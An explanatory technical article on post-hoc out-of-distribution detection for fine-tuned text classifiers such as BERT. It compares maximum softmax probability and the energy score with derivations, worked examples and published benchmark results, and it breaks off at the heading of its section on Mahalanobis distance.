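# Out-of-distribution scores for fine-tuned text classifiers: energy, softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance at 95 percent recall

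## Text classifiers and inputs they were not trained on

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to flag spam, help desks use them to route tickets, and chatbot operators use them to check whether a reply is safe to show. Unless the developers add a "none of these" label, the classifier assigns one of its labels even to text unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such texts before anyone acts on the label. Many detection methods compute a single score from the trained classifier. A higher score means the text looks more familiar, and a text that scores below a chosen threshold is treated as foreign. Scores rarely separate familiar and foreign texts perfectly, so the practical measure is how many foreign texts pass a threshold set to keep about 95 percent of the familiar ones.

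Large language models can also classify text when prompted, but small specialised classifiers remain in use because they are fast and cheap. In the practitioner guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) puts a specialised model at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision. A large language model that writes out its answer typically takes between half a second and five seconds, and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. Roitman notes that these figures vary a lot with hardware and model size.

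### From text to label

Most classifiers in this field begin as a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text. Google's BERT is the standard example. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random, masked most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals. At that stage the network has no list of labels, so it cannot classify anything.

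Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as headlines that editors have sorted by topic. The developers add one new layer, the classification head, and then adjust every weight in the network so that the correct label gets a higher probability. This takes little computation. Anyone can reproduce any of the results of Devlin and colleagues in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of Google's machine-learning hardware.

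The finished classifier handles a text in a fixed series of steps, which Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, describe for the base version of BERT. Software first splits the text into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker token in front. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so longer texts have to lose some. The network's twelve layers then turn every token into a vector of 768 numbers, and the vector at the marker's position stands for the whole text. That vector is the embedding, $z$. The head multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights $W$ and, in the usual form, adds a vector of constants $b$:

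$$v = Wz + b$$

The result $v$ holds one number for each of the $K$ classes. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts the whole set into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

A news classifier with three topics, politics, sport and business, might give a headline about a cabinet reshuffle the logits 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0, in that order. Softmax converts these to 92.6, 2.8 and 4.6 percent, so the label is politics. Inputs unlike its training data could include a tweet about an election, a review of a film about a boxer, and a football report in Portuguese. The film review might get the logits 0.4, 1.9 and 0.1, which become 16, 72 and 12 percent, so the classifier labels it sport. It would also assign a topic to a shopping list, because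 any string of tokens yields an embedding, three logits and three probabilities that add up to 100 percent. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so three low logits and three high ones can produce identical probabilities.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the situation resembles a real experiment in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023). Baran, Baran and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on HuffPost headlines from seven topics. They then fed it tweets, reviews of films and businesses, and texts in nine other languages.

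A classifier sometimes spreads its probabilities evenly over the three topics when a text is unlike its training data, but fine-tuning does not guarantee this. Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that the usual training procedure makes the softmax output approximate the probability of each label given the input, within the training data. This probability assumes that the input comes from the same distribution as the training data. A film review can share enough vocabulary with boxing reports to make sport by far the most likely of the three topics. A 95 percent probability for sport would then be reasonable under that assumption, even though the review fits none of the topics.

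### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out examples from the same collection as the training data. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) call the premise behind this practice the closed-world assumption, and contrast it with the open world that a deployed system faces. Their example is a dialogue system trained on a finite set of user intents, the things a user may want done, which then receives an endless variety of requests.

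An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source and label set as the classifier's training data. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or belongs to none of the trained classes. "Training data" here means the labelled examples of the task, not the much larger pre-training corpus, as Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) make explicit in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. A Wikipedia article about volcanoes may well have been part of BERT's pre-training, but it is still OOD for the three-topic news classifier. Because the distinction depends on the task, a text can be ID for one classifier and OOD for another. In a second experiment, Baran and colleagues trained separate classifiers on newsgroup posts about computers, sports and politics, and each time used the posts on the other two subjects as the OOD set.

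Formally, the training examples are samples from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of texts and labels, and an OOD example is a sample from some other distribution. Nobody can inspect $P(X,Y)$ for news, so researchers use datasets instead. They take ID examples from the test split of the training collection, and OOD examples from another dataset or from classes they held out of training. Every reported error rate is therefore specific to a pair of ID and OOD sets, and the choice of pair can matter as much as the choice of score.

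### Kinds of shift

The most widely used way to sort the pairs comes from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They split the features of a text into two parts. Semantic features, such as the sentiment words in a film review, vary with the label. Background features, such as genre or formality, have the same distribution whatever the label. For a background feature $\phi_b$ and a label $y$ this means

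$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$$

while for a semantic feature the two sides differ. A semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, and the typical cause is a class that the training data lacked. A flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers has met one. In a background shift the classes stay the same and the source, style or length of the text changes. Film reviews and book reviews praise with much the same words ("best", "beautifully") while the surrounding vocabulary moves from "movie" to "book". Some papers use the name non-semantic shift for this.

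Real inputs often shift in both ways at once, and Arora and colleagues sort them by the dominant shift. They exclude texts meant for a different task, reasoning that users typically know what a system is for. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this cross-task setting, with sentiment data as ID and news data as OOD, as one of three in common use. How realistic the setting is depends on who can submit text to the classifier.

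Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject text with only a background shift. The election tweet belongs under politics, and the news classifier may well label it correctly. Arora and colleagues measured how accuracy holds up in such cases. A sentiment classifier they trained on single sentences from film reviews was 93.8 percent accurate on similar sentences and 94.4 percent accurate on Yelp's business reviews. One they trained on Yelp fell from 98.2 to 88.9 percent on the film sentences. A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another lost 22.6 points when the dataset changed. They suggest that where models generalise well, the effort might be better spent on adapting the classifier to the new domain than on detecting it. Chen and colleagues reply that accuracy tends to drop significantly, and that rejection is the practical, conservative choice where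 mistakes have serious consequences.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines the inputs to detect as those to which the model cannot generalise, or to which its owners do not want it to, so the answer depends on the application. A medical classifier may have to refuse anything from an unfamiliar hospital, while a sentiment classifier that refuses book reviews is only an inconvenience. This affects how to interpret error rates on background shift, because the benchmark counts accepting the election tweet as an error even if the classifier labelled it correctly.

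Researchers also grade OOD inputs by distance. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit Winkens and colleagues (2020) with the split into near-OOD inputs, which are harder to detect, and far-OOD inputs, which are easier. In their image examples, for a classifier of a hundred kinds of animals, plants and objects, photographs of house numbers are far-OOD and photographs from ten other everyday classes are near-OOD. The best detectors of the time ranked an image from the trained classes above an OOD image almost 99 percent of the time for the house numbers and about 85 percent of the time for the everyday classes. Fort and colleagues raised the latter figure to 96 percent with a large pre-trained model. *OpenOOD* (2022), an image benchmark, bases the split on the type of shift. Its near-OOD sets have only a semantic shift, and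 its far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of domain.

Baran and colleagues carried the idea over to text and sorted their datasets by human intuition about theme, task and sentence form. Their near group holds the HuffPost topics that they had left out of training, along with the tweets, although tweets also differ from headlines in style. Reviews are far, and other languages form a separate group that they call distinct. For the three-topic classifier the two vocabularies line up only loosely:

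| Input | Type of shift | Distance, as Baran and colleagues group such texts |
|---|---|---|
| Headline about a volcano, same newspaper | Semantic | Near |
| Tweet about an election | Background | Near |
| Review of a film about a boxer | Both | Far |
| Football report in Portuguese | Background | Distinct |

### Accept or hold back

All the detectors share one decision rule. Software computes a score $S(x)$ for the input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

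$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

If the verdict is ID, the system uses the classifier's label. If it is OOD, the system withholds the label and the operator decides what happens next. In the document-processing platform that Baran and colleagues have in mind, the text goes to a human reviewer, so the threshold $\lambda$ affects how much text people must review. Recall on ID data is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and $\lambda$ is conventionally set to make it 95 percent. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold. Suppose 10,000 ID headlines and 500 OOD inputs arrive in a day and FPR95 is 40 percent. Reviewers then get 500 headlines they did not need to see, and 200 OOD inputs receive a topic label.

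The scores use different parts of the classifier. Some, such as maximum softmax probability and the energy score, use the probabilities or the logits. Others, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the input's embedding lies from those of the training texts.

A post-hoc score is computed from a trained classifier without changing its weights. Other methods change the training itself. Lang and colleagues describe some that add an extra class for OOD texts and others that train the model to spread its probabilities evenly over a collection of outliers. Training with outliers can work very well, but the outliers have to be collected, and Yang and colleagues caution that the results can depend heavily on how closely they resemble the OOD inputs the classifier later receives. A post-hoc score needs no OOD examples and no new training run, which Yang and colleagues say can be prohibitively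 expensive in production.

Post-hoc scores also leave the classifier's labels unchanged. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) lists preserving performance on the main task among the requirements for any detector. Post-hoc scores meet that requirement by construction, except that the 5 percent of familiar texts below the threshold no longer get an automatic label. Most of the eight methods that Baran and colleagues tested first need a pass over training or validation data to estimate some statistics. A post-hoc score can only use differences that training left in the network, so the same score may work much better on one classifier than on another with equal accuracy.

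### Unfamiliar texts and doubtful labels

OOD detection is easy to confuse with selective prediction, an older technique that lets a classifier abstain when its label is likely to be wrong. It is also known as classification with a reject option, and *SelectiveNet* (2019) traces it to work by Chow in 1957. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern networks with a method that rejects as many inputs as needed to meet an error rate the user chooses. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method could guarantee 2 percent error with probability 99.9 percent while still answering for almost 60 percent of the test images, where an answer counted as right if the true class was among the top five guesses. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), its score was the maximum softmax probability, which is also the baseline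 score for OOD detection.

Selective prediction and OOD detection use the same mechanism but should reject different inputs. A headline about a government subsidy for a football stadium is ordinary ID text, but it could plausibly be labeled politics, sport or business. Selective prediction should reject the headline if the classifier would mislabel it. An OOD detector should accept it, because it comes from the same source as the training data, and reject the film review.

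A score can get better at detecting OOD inputs by getting worse at rejecting inputs that the classifier mislabels. Xia and Bouganis showed this on photographs, with 200 ImageNet classes as ID and pictures from the nature site iNaturalist as OOD. The energy score separated ID from OOD better than maximum softmax probability did. The gain came from misclassified ID pictures, whose scores energy raised into the range of the correctly classified ones. The scores of OOD pictures hardly changed relative to those of correctly classified ID pictures. This improves OOD detection, where the goal is to accept every ID input, but it is worse for anyone who only wants correct labels, because softmax probability had rejected many of the pictures that the classifier mislabeled.

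One remedy is to check separately whether an input is in-distribution and whether the classifier's answer deserves trust. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* with two scores, each with its own threshold, and a label must pass both checks. On image benchmarks, this gave more reliable classifiers than a single score did. The gain was clear when the out-of-distribution images were far from the training data and marginal when they were near.

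## Maximum softmax probability and the energy score

A classifier that returns a label has already computed a probability for it, and that probability can serve as a post-hoc score with no extra work. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the $K$ softmax probabilities:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The maximum softmax probability ranges from $1/K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely, to 1. Computing it doesn't require the network's weights or training data, so customers of a commercial classifier can use it if the provider returns probabilities.

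### The baseline and its first tests on text

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a detector. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed that the maximum softmax probability tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A detector only needs this ordering, so it can use the probability even though they did not trust it as a measure of confidence. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a lot, and their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 percent.

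They measured that order with AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Chance is 50 percent. Their text networks were small because BERT did not exist yet. The sentiment classifier averaged the word vectors of a film review and applied one linear layer. The topic classifiers were trained on some of the subjects in a newsgroup or Reuters news collection, and the remaining subjects served as OOD text. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on tweets and weblogs.

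| Trained on | OOD text | AUROC (%) | Average MSP on the OOD text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| Film reviews, sentiment | Snippets by professional film critics | 94 | 63 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75 | 65 |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other Reuters subjects | 92 | 72 |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | 95 | 47 |
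| *Wall Street Journal*, parts of speech | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| *Wall Street Journal*, parts of speech | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

The average maximum probability on OOD text is a poor guide to how well MSP separates it from ID text. OOD subjects in the six-subject Reuters test averaged 72 percent and the OOD newsgroups 65 percent, yet MSP separated the Reuters subjects far better because the ID texts in that test scored even higher. The sentiment classifier's average of 62 percent is close to the minimum of 50 percent that a two-class classifier can give its predicted label. MSP almost completely failed to detect the weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel note were unusually close to the newswire the tagger was trained on.

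### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a replacement that depends on the size of the logits as well as on the differences between them. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{v_k/T}$$

where $T$ is a positive constant called the temperature, usually set to 1. At $T=1$ the sum is simply the denominator of the softmax function. The name comes from energy-based models, a family of models in which a low energy marks a likely state, and $E$ corresponds to the free energy of physics. Familiar text should have low energy, so the score is the negative energy, $S_E(x) = -E(x)$. Papers differ on the sign, and some call $E$ itself the score.

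The exponential lets the largest logit dominate the sum. At $T=1$,

$$\max_k v_k \;\le\; S_E(x) \;\le\; \max_k v_k + \log K$$

and negative energy reaches the upper limit only when all the logits are equal. For three classes $\log K$ is 1.1, so the score never strays far from the largest logit. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accordingly describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit.

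Take the news classifier with the classes politics, sport and business, and give it three texts. The logits are again invented.

| Text | Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline about a cabinet reshuffle (ID) | 8, 1, 0 | 0.9988 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Review of a novel about a prime minister (OOD) | 4, −3, −4 | 0.9988 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Headline about a subsidy for a football stadium (ID) | 8, 8, 0 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.69 |

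For the reshuffle headline, the exponentials are 2981.0, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 2984.7. MSP is 2981.0 divided by 2984.7, and negative energy is the logarithm of 2984.7. In the novel review, as in this headline, the largest logit exceeds the other two by 7 and 8, so the probabilities are identical. But every logit is four lower, and so is the negative energy. A threshold of 6 on negative energy would accept both headlines and reject the review. No threshold on MSP can do that, because any threshold that accepts the stadium headline also accepts the review.

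The stadium headline has the highest negative energy of the three, higher than the headline that is plainly about politics, because two large exponentials add up to more than one large exponential does. Energy also has a weakness that this example doesn't show, which is that an OOD text that strongly resembles two classes at once, such as a film review about a boxer who runs for president, would have its score raised in the same way.

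### What the largest probability leaves out

The two scores are linked by an identity that Liu and colleagues derive for $T=1$. Write $v_{\max}$ for the largest logit and take the logarithm of MSP:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \log \frac{e^{v_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}} = v_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{v_j} = E(x) + v_{\max}$$

The log of the MSP is $-8.0012 + 8 = -0.0012$ for the reshuffle headline and $-4.0012 + 4 = -0.0012$ for the novel review. Liu and colleagues use the identity to explain why MSP can separate ID from OOD inputs poorly. ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit than OOD inputs, so much of the signal cancels when the two terms are added. In one of their examples, a picture from the training distribution and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

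*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) applies the same identity to text classifiers that identify user intents, and presents it as a "theoretical proof" that energy is the better score. The identity cannot prove this, because it holds for any logits, including those of a network whose largest logit is unrelated to how familiar the input is. Energy benefits from the extra term only if OOD texts get smaller logits, which has to be tested.

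Rearranging gives $S_E(x) = v_{\max} - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$. The term $-\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$ is zero when the classifier is certain and grows as its confidence falls. Among texts with the same largest logit, the energy score is therefore higher for those with less confident predictions. This is consistent with Xia and Bouganis's finding that energy raised the scores of ID photographs that the classifier mislabelled.

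The precise quantity that MSP leaves out is the overall level of the logits. Let $m(x)$ be their average. Since $\log p_k = v_k - S_E(x)$ for every class, averaging over the classes gives

$$S_E(x) = m(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

The second part can be computed from the full set of softmax probabilities. In the example it is 5.00 for both the reshuffle headline and the novel review, so the difference between 8.00 and 4.00 comes entirely from their average logits, 3 and −1. The average logit $m(x)$ is therefore the only part of the energy that cannot be recovered from the probabilities.

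### How training moves the energy

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of ID inputs. Classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a text with correct label $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y = -v_y + \log \sum_j e^{v_j}$$

The loss falls when the correct logit rises or when the other logits drop. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) gives the gradient for each logit as $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A small step of size $\eta$ against this gradient raises the correct logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and lowers each other logit by $\eta p_j$. The largest logit largely determines the energy, and on training data it is normally the correct one, so Liu and colleagues conclude that training lowers the energy overall.

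Working out the sizes shows when this holds. Negative energy responds to each logit in proportion to that class's probability, so one small step changes it by

$$\Delta S_E \approx \eta\Big(p_y - \sum_{k} p_k^2\Big)$$

The energy of a politics headline with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent falls by $0.16\eta$ when the correct class is the one at 70 percent. If the correct class were the one at 10 percent, the energy would rise by $0.44\eta$. The sum of the squared probabilities never exceeds the largest probability, so the bracket is never negative for a text that the classifier already labels correctly. A fine-tuned classifier labels most of its training texts correctly, and the conclusion of Liu and colleagues holds for those texts.

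But the gradient calculation treats each text's logits as if training adjusted them separately. A real training step changes weights that all texts share, including OOD texts, so it can lower their energy too. The loss is computed only on ID texts and does nothing to prevent this. The calculation therefore explains low ID energy, but not the higher OOD energy that a detector needs.

### Energy as a density

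Liu and colleagues also give a more ambitious justification. An energy-based model turns energies into a probability density by exponentiating and normalising. At $T=1$,

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = S_E(x) - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the sum or integral of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs. Nobody can compute $Z$ for realistic inputs, but it is the same for every one of them. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) repeats the usual conclusion that the detector can therefore ignore it. On this reading, ranking texts by negative energy is ranking them by how probable they are, and a text with high energy is one that the training distribution rarely produces. Liu and colleagues call energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

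The formula defines a density, as it would with almost any other function in place of $E$, but the training loss does not determine whether this is the density of the training data. Adding the same amount $c(x)$ to every logit of a text raises the negative energy by $c(x)$ but leaves the probabilities, the label and the loss unchanged. For example, a second news classifier could give the novel review the logits 9, 2 and 1 instead of 4, −3 and −4. It would assign the review the same probabilities as the original classifier, but its negative energy for the review would be 9.00, above that of the reshuffle headline. Because $c(x)$ can differ for each input, classifiers with identical probabilities can rank texts by energy in any order, whether the texts are from the training data or OOD.

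Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues pointed out this freedom in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), a year before the energy score appeared. Shifting the logits has no effect in a normal classifier, so a network could use the spare degree of freedom to represent $p(x)$. The network has to learn to do this, so they added a term to the training objective. The term's gradient has two parts. One lowers the energy at the training inputs, and the other raises it at inputs to which the model currently assigns high probability, which a slow sampling procedure has to generate. Cross-entropy alone has no counterpart to the second part. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) builds the same energy from the logits of a text classifier and also trains it.

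Density also seems doubtful as the explanation for the energy score's success. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network to learn the density of its inputs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it against house numbers, photographs from the related CIFAR-100 collection and portraits of celebrities. Ranking by the learned density gave AUROCs of 67, 67 and 75 percent, while ranking by the same network's MSP gave 89, 87 and 79 percent. Liu and colleagues compared these numbers with the energy of an ordinary classifier, which reached 91, 87 and 78 percent. The comparison is loose because the networks differ in more than their training objective, but the network that had learned a density came out well behind the ordinary classifier when the same formula was used to rank inputs for both.

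Burapacheep and Li (2024) write in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* that energy computed from ordinary logits "does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood", although Li was one of the researchers behind the energy score. To get a score that does, they train the network so that embeddings and class vectors all have length one and each class follows a specified distribution on the sphere. The logarithm of the softmax denominator then equals the log-density under that model, up to a constant. This guarantee depends on the special training, so it does not extend to a classifier already fine-tuned in the usual way.

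### Where the offset comes from

A network cannot add an arbitrary $c(x)$ to its logits at will, and the shape of the classification head shows what it can do. Since $v = Wz + b$, with one row of $W$ for each class, the average logit is

$$m(x) = \bar{w} \cdot z + \bar{b}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows and $\bar{b}$ the average of the constants. The gradient of the loss for row $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,z$. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the labels, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero. Whatever one row gains, the others lose, and $\bar{w}$ does not move.

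Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that gradient descent in continuous time conserves the sum of a softmax classification layer's class weights for each entry of the embedding. The layer has no other conserved quantity that is independent of these sums. Weight decay, which is commonly added to training and shrinks all weights a little at each step, shrinks these sums towards zero.

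Developers normally start the head from small random weights, so under plain gradient descent $\bar{w}$ keeps its small random starting value. The only part of the energy that does not affect MSP, $m(x)$, is therefore the embedding's projection on a random direction that training leaves unchanged. Fine-tuning can still alter $m(x)$ by altering the embedding $z$, but the large difference in average logits between the reshuffle headline and the novel review does not itself reduce the cross-entropy loss.

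Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. With three or more classes, Adam's updates to the rows may not sum to zero even when the gradients do. For example, if the gradients for one entry in three rows are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Adam's first steps are all about the same size, with one up and two down, so they don't cancel. In a classifier with many classes, $\bar{w}$ can therefore drift during fine-tuning, which may affect the energy score for better or worse.

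### Two classes

With two classes the balance survives Adam, and energy and MSP come close to being the same detector. What follows is a derivation and not an experimental result. Let $s = v_1 + v_2$ be the sum of the two logits and $d = v_1 - v_2$ their difference. Then

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|d|}}, \qquad S_E = \frac{s}{2} + \log\!\left(2\cosh\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

Both expressions increase with $|d|$, so if $s$ is the same for every text, the two scores rank texts in the same order. Thresholds that keep 95 percent of ID texts then accept the same OOD texts, and the two scores have the same FPR95 and AUROC. This happens, for example, when a sentiment classifier's two logits are always opposite, so that $s = 0$. If it gives one review the logits 3 and −3 and another 1 and −1, their MSPs are 0.998 and 0.88 and their negative energies are 3.00 and 1.13.

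Training tends to keep this nearly true. The gradients of the loss with respect to the two logits are $p_1 - y_1$ and $p_2 - y_2$. Because the probabilities and the labels each add up to 1, one gradient is the negative of the other. The gradients for corresponding weights in the two rows of $W$ are therefore opposite too. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. Opposite gradients give opposite averages and equal squares, so the two weights take opposite steps and the sum of the rows doesn't change. If that sum starts small, $s$ is small for most texts.

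Weight decay and rounding both disturb this in real training. Uppaal and colleagues describe a typical recipe for RoBERTa, with ten passes through the data using Adam, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of 0.01. If the optimiser applies the decay separately from the gradient, each step shrinks the sum towards zero by one part in ten million, or by about 1 percent over 100,000 steps, which hardly matters. Rounding may matter more. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard software rounds the correct logit's gradient to zero once that logit is much larger than the others. The gradients then no longer add up to zero, and only the wrong logit keeps moving. This happens when a classifier has become almost certain about its training texts, as fine-tuned classifiers often do.

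Spam filters and sentiment classifiers usually have two classes, so switching from MSP to energy is unlikely to bring a gain predictable from the training objective.

### The first evidence, on images

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score in 2020, only on image classifiers. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, and used six other image datasets as OOD sets. They computed MSP and energy from the same trained network, so any difference between them was due to the score. They also reported results for Mahalanobis distance, which uses the embedding instead of the logits. The table shows FPR95 in percent, where lower is better.

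| OOD pictures | CIFAR-10: MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100: MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3 | 52.8 | 15.0 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 39.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.5 | 35.6 | 12.9 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 57.5 |
| Places365 | 59.5 | 40.1 | 68.6 | 82.8 | 80.6 | 88.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8 | 8.3 | 39.2 | 66.5 | 35.3 | 91.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2 | 27.6 | 42.6 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 21.2 |
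| iSUN | 56.0 | 33.7 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 26.1 |
| Average | 51.0 | 33.0 | 37.1 | 80.4 | 73.6 | 54.0 |

The energy score became known for its 18-point improvement over MSP in FPR95 on CIFAR-10, where it had the lower FPR95 on all six out-of-distribution sets. Its gain in AUROC was smaller. The average rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 percent, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. Energy was better than MSP at the threshold used for FPR95, but not much better at ranking images in general. Mahalanobis distance had the highest average AUROC of the three, 93.3 percent, although energy had the lower FPR95.

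On CIFAR-100 the gain is smaller, and about three quarters of the difference between the averages comes from the cropped LSUN pictures, where energy nearly halved the error. Over the other five sets the averages are 83.2 percent for MSP and 81.3 percent for energy, so both detectors let through more than four in five OOD pictures. Mahalanobis distance beat both by a wide margin on four of the six sets and was the worst on the other two, so its average of 54.0 percent describes none of its results well.

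These averages depend on the choice of test sets, and the three scores have ranked differently elsewhere. Burapacheep and Li compared them on ImageNet, with a thousand classes and a larger network. On sets of OOD pictures far from the training classes, the average FPR95 was 51.5 percent for MSP, 38.4 for energy and 62.9 for Mahalanobis distance. On a set of near-OOD pictures, the figures were 56.9, 60.6 and 78.8. Energy still did better than MSP on the far sets but did worse on the near one. Mahalanobis distance, clearly the best score on CIFAR-100, was the worst in both cases.

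Liu and colleagues also retrained their network with a large set of outlier images, lowering the energy of ID images and raising that of the outliers, which reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 3.3 percent. Because this changes the weights, the score is no longer post-hoc. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that such training is equivalent to training a separate detector to distinguish ID images from outliers.

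### Maximum logit, entropy and temperature

The same logits yield several other scores. The simplest is the largest logit, which *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed as a baseline for classifiers with many classes. When many classes are similar, a classifier can split the probability for an ordinary ID picture among several of them, which gives it a low MSP. This split does not lower the largest logit, which is 8 for both the reshuffle headline and the stadium headline, whereas MSP halves and negative energy goes up by 0.69. Like energy, the largest logit changes when every logit shifts by the same amount, so the loss does not determine its overall level either.

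Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities over all the classes:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

A low value of $H$ means a concentrated prediction, so the score is $-H$. It can rank inputs differently from MSP only when there are at least three classes. Probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent and of 50, 25 and 25 percent have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which differs from negative entropy only by a constant, and its results closely followed those of MSP. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites a generalised entropy score from 2023 that works on the softmax output of any trained classifier. Scores of this type, like MSP, cannot distinguish the reshuffle headline from the novel review, because the classifier gives both texts the same probabilities.

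MSP has an optional temperature setting, a number $T$ that divides all the logits before the softmax. A $T$ greater than 1 makes the probabilities more even. In a two-class classifier this does not change how MSP ranks texts, because the probability still depends only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes the ranking can change, and at very high temperatures MSP ranks texts by how far the largest logit is above the average logit. ODIN, an out-of-distribution detector for images, combines a high temperature with a small change to the input.

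A high temperature does not help energy. Liu and colleagues raised $T$ from 1 to 1000 on CIFAR-10, and FPR95 got worse as they did so, which is why they recommend leaving $T$ at 1. The formula suggests a reason. For large $T$,

$$S_E(x) \approx T \log K + m(x)$$

so the score approaches the average logit plus a constant. The average logit is the part of the energy that the training loss does not fix, and what the loss did shape, the gaps between the classes, fades from the score as $T$ grows.

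Which of these scores is best depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares MSP, energy and the largest logit on three image classifiers. Each score had the lowest FPR95 on one classifier, and MSP was much worse than energy on the one where energy was best. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) examined 28 post-hoc scores and found that several largely duplicate one another while others carry complementary information. Because no score is best on every dataset, they describe the current best practice as testing all of them on the developer's own data. This assumes that the developer already has examples of the OOD inputs the classifier will receive.

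MSP, energy, the largest logit and entropy all depend only on the $K$ logits, a limitation that *CORE* (2026) calls a blind spot. The news classifier reduces an embedding of 768 numbers to three logits, so each method gives two texts with the same logits the same score, however far apart their embeddings are.

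## Mahalanobis distance and other distances between embeddings

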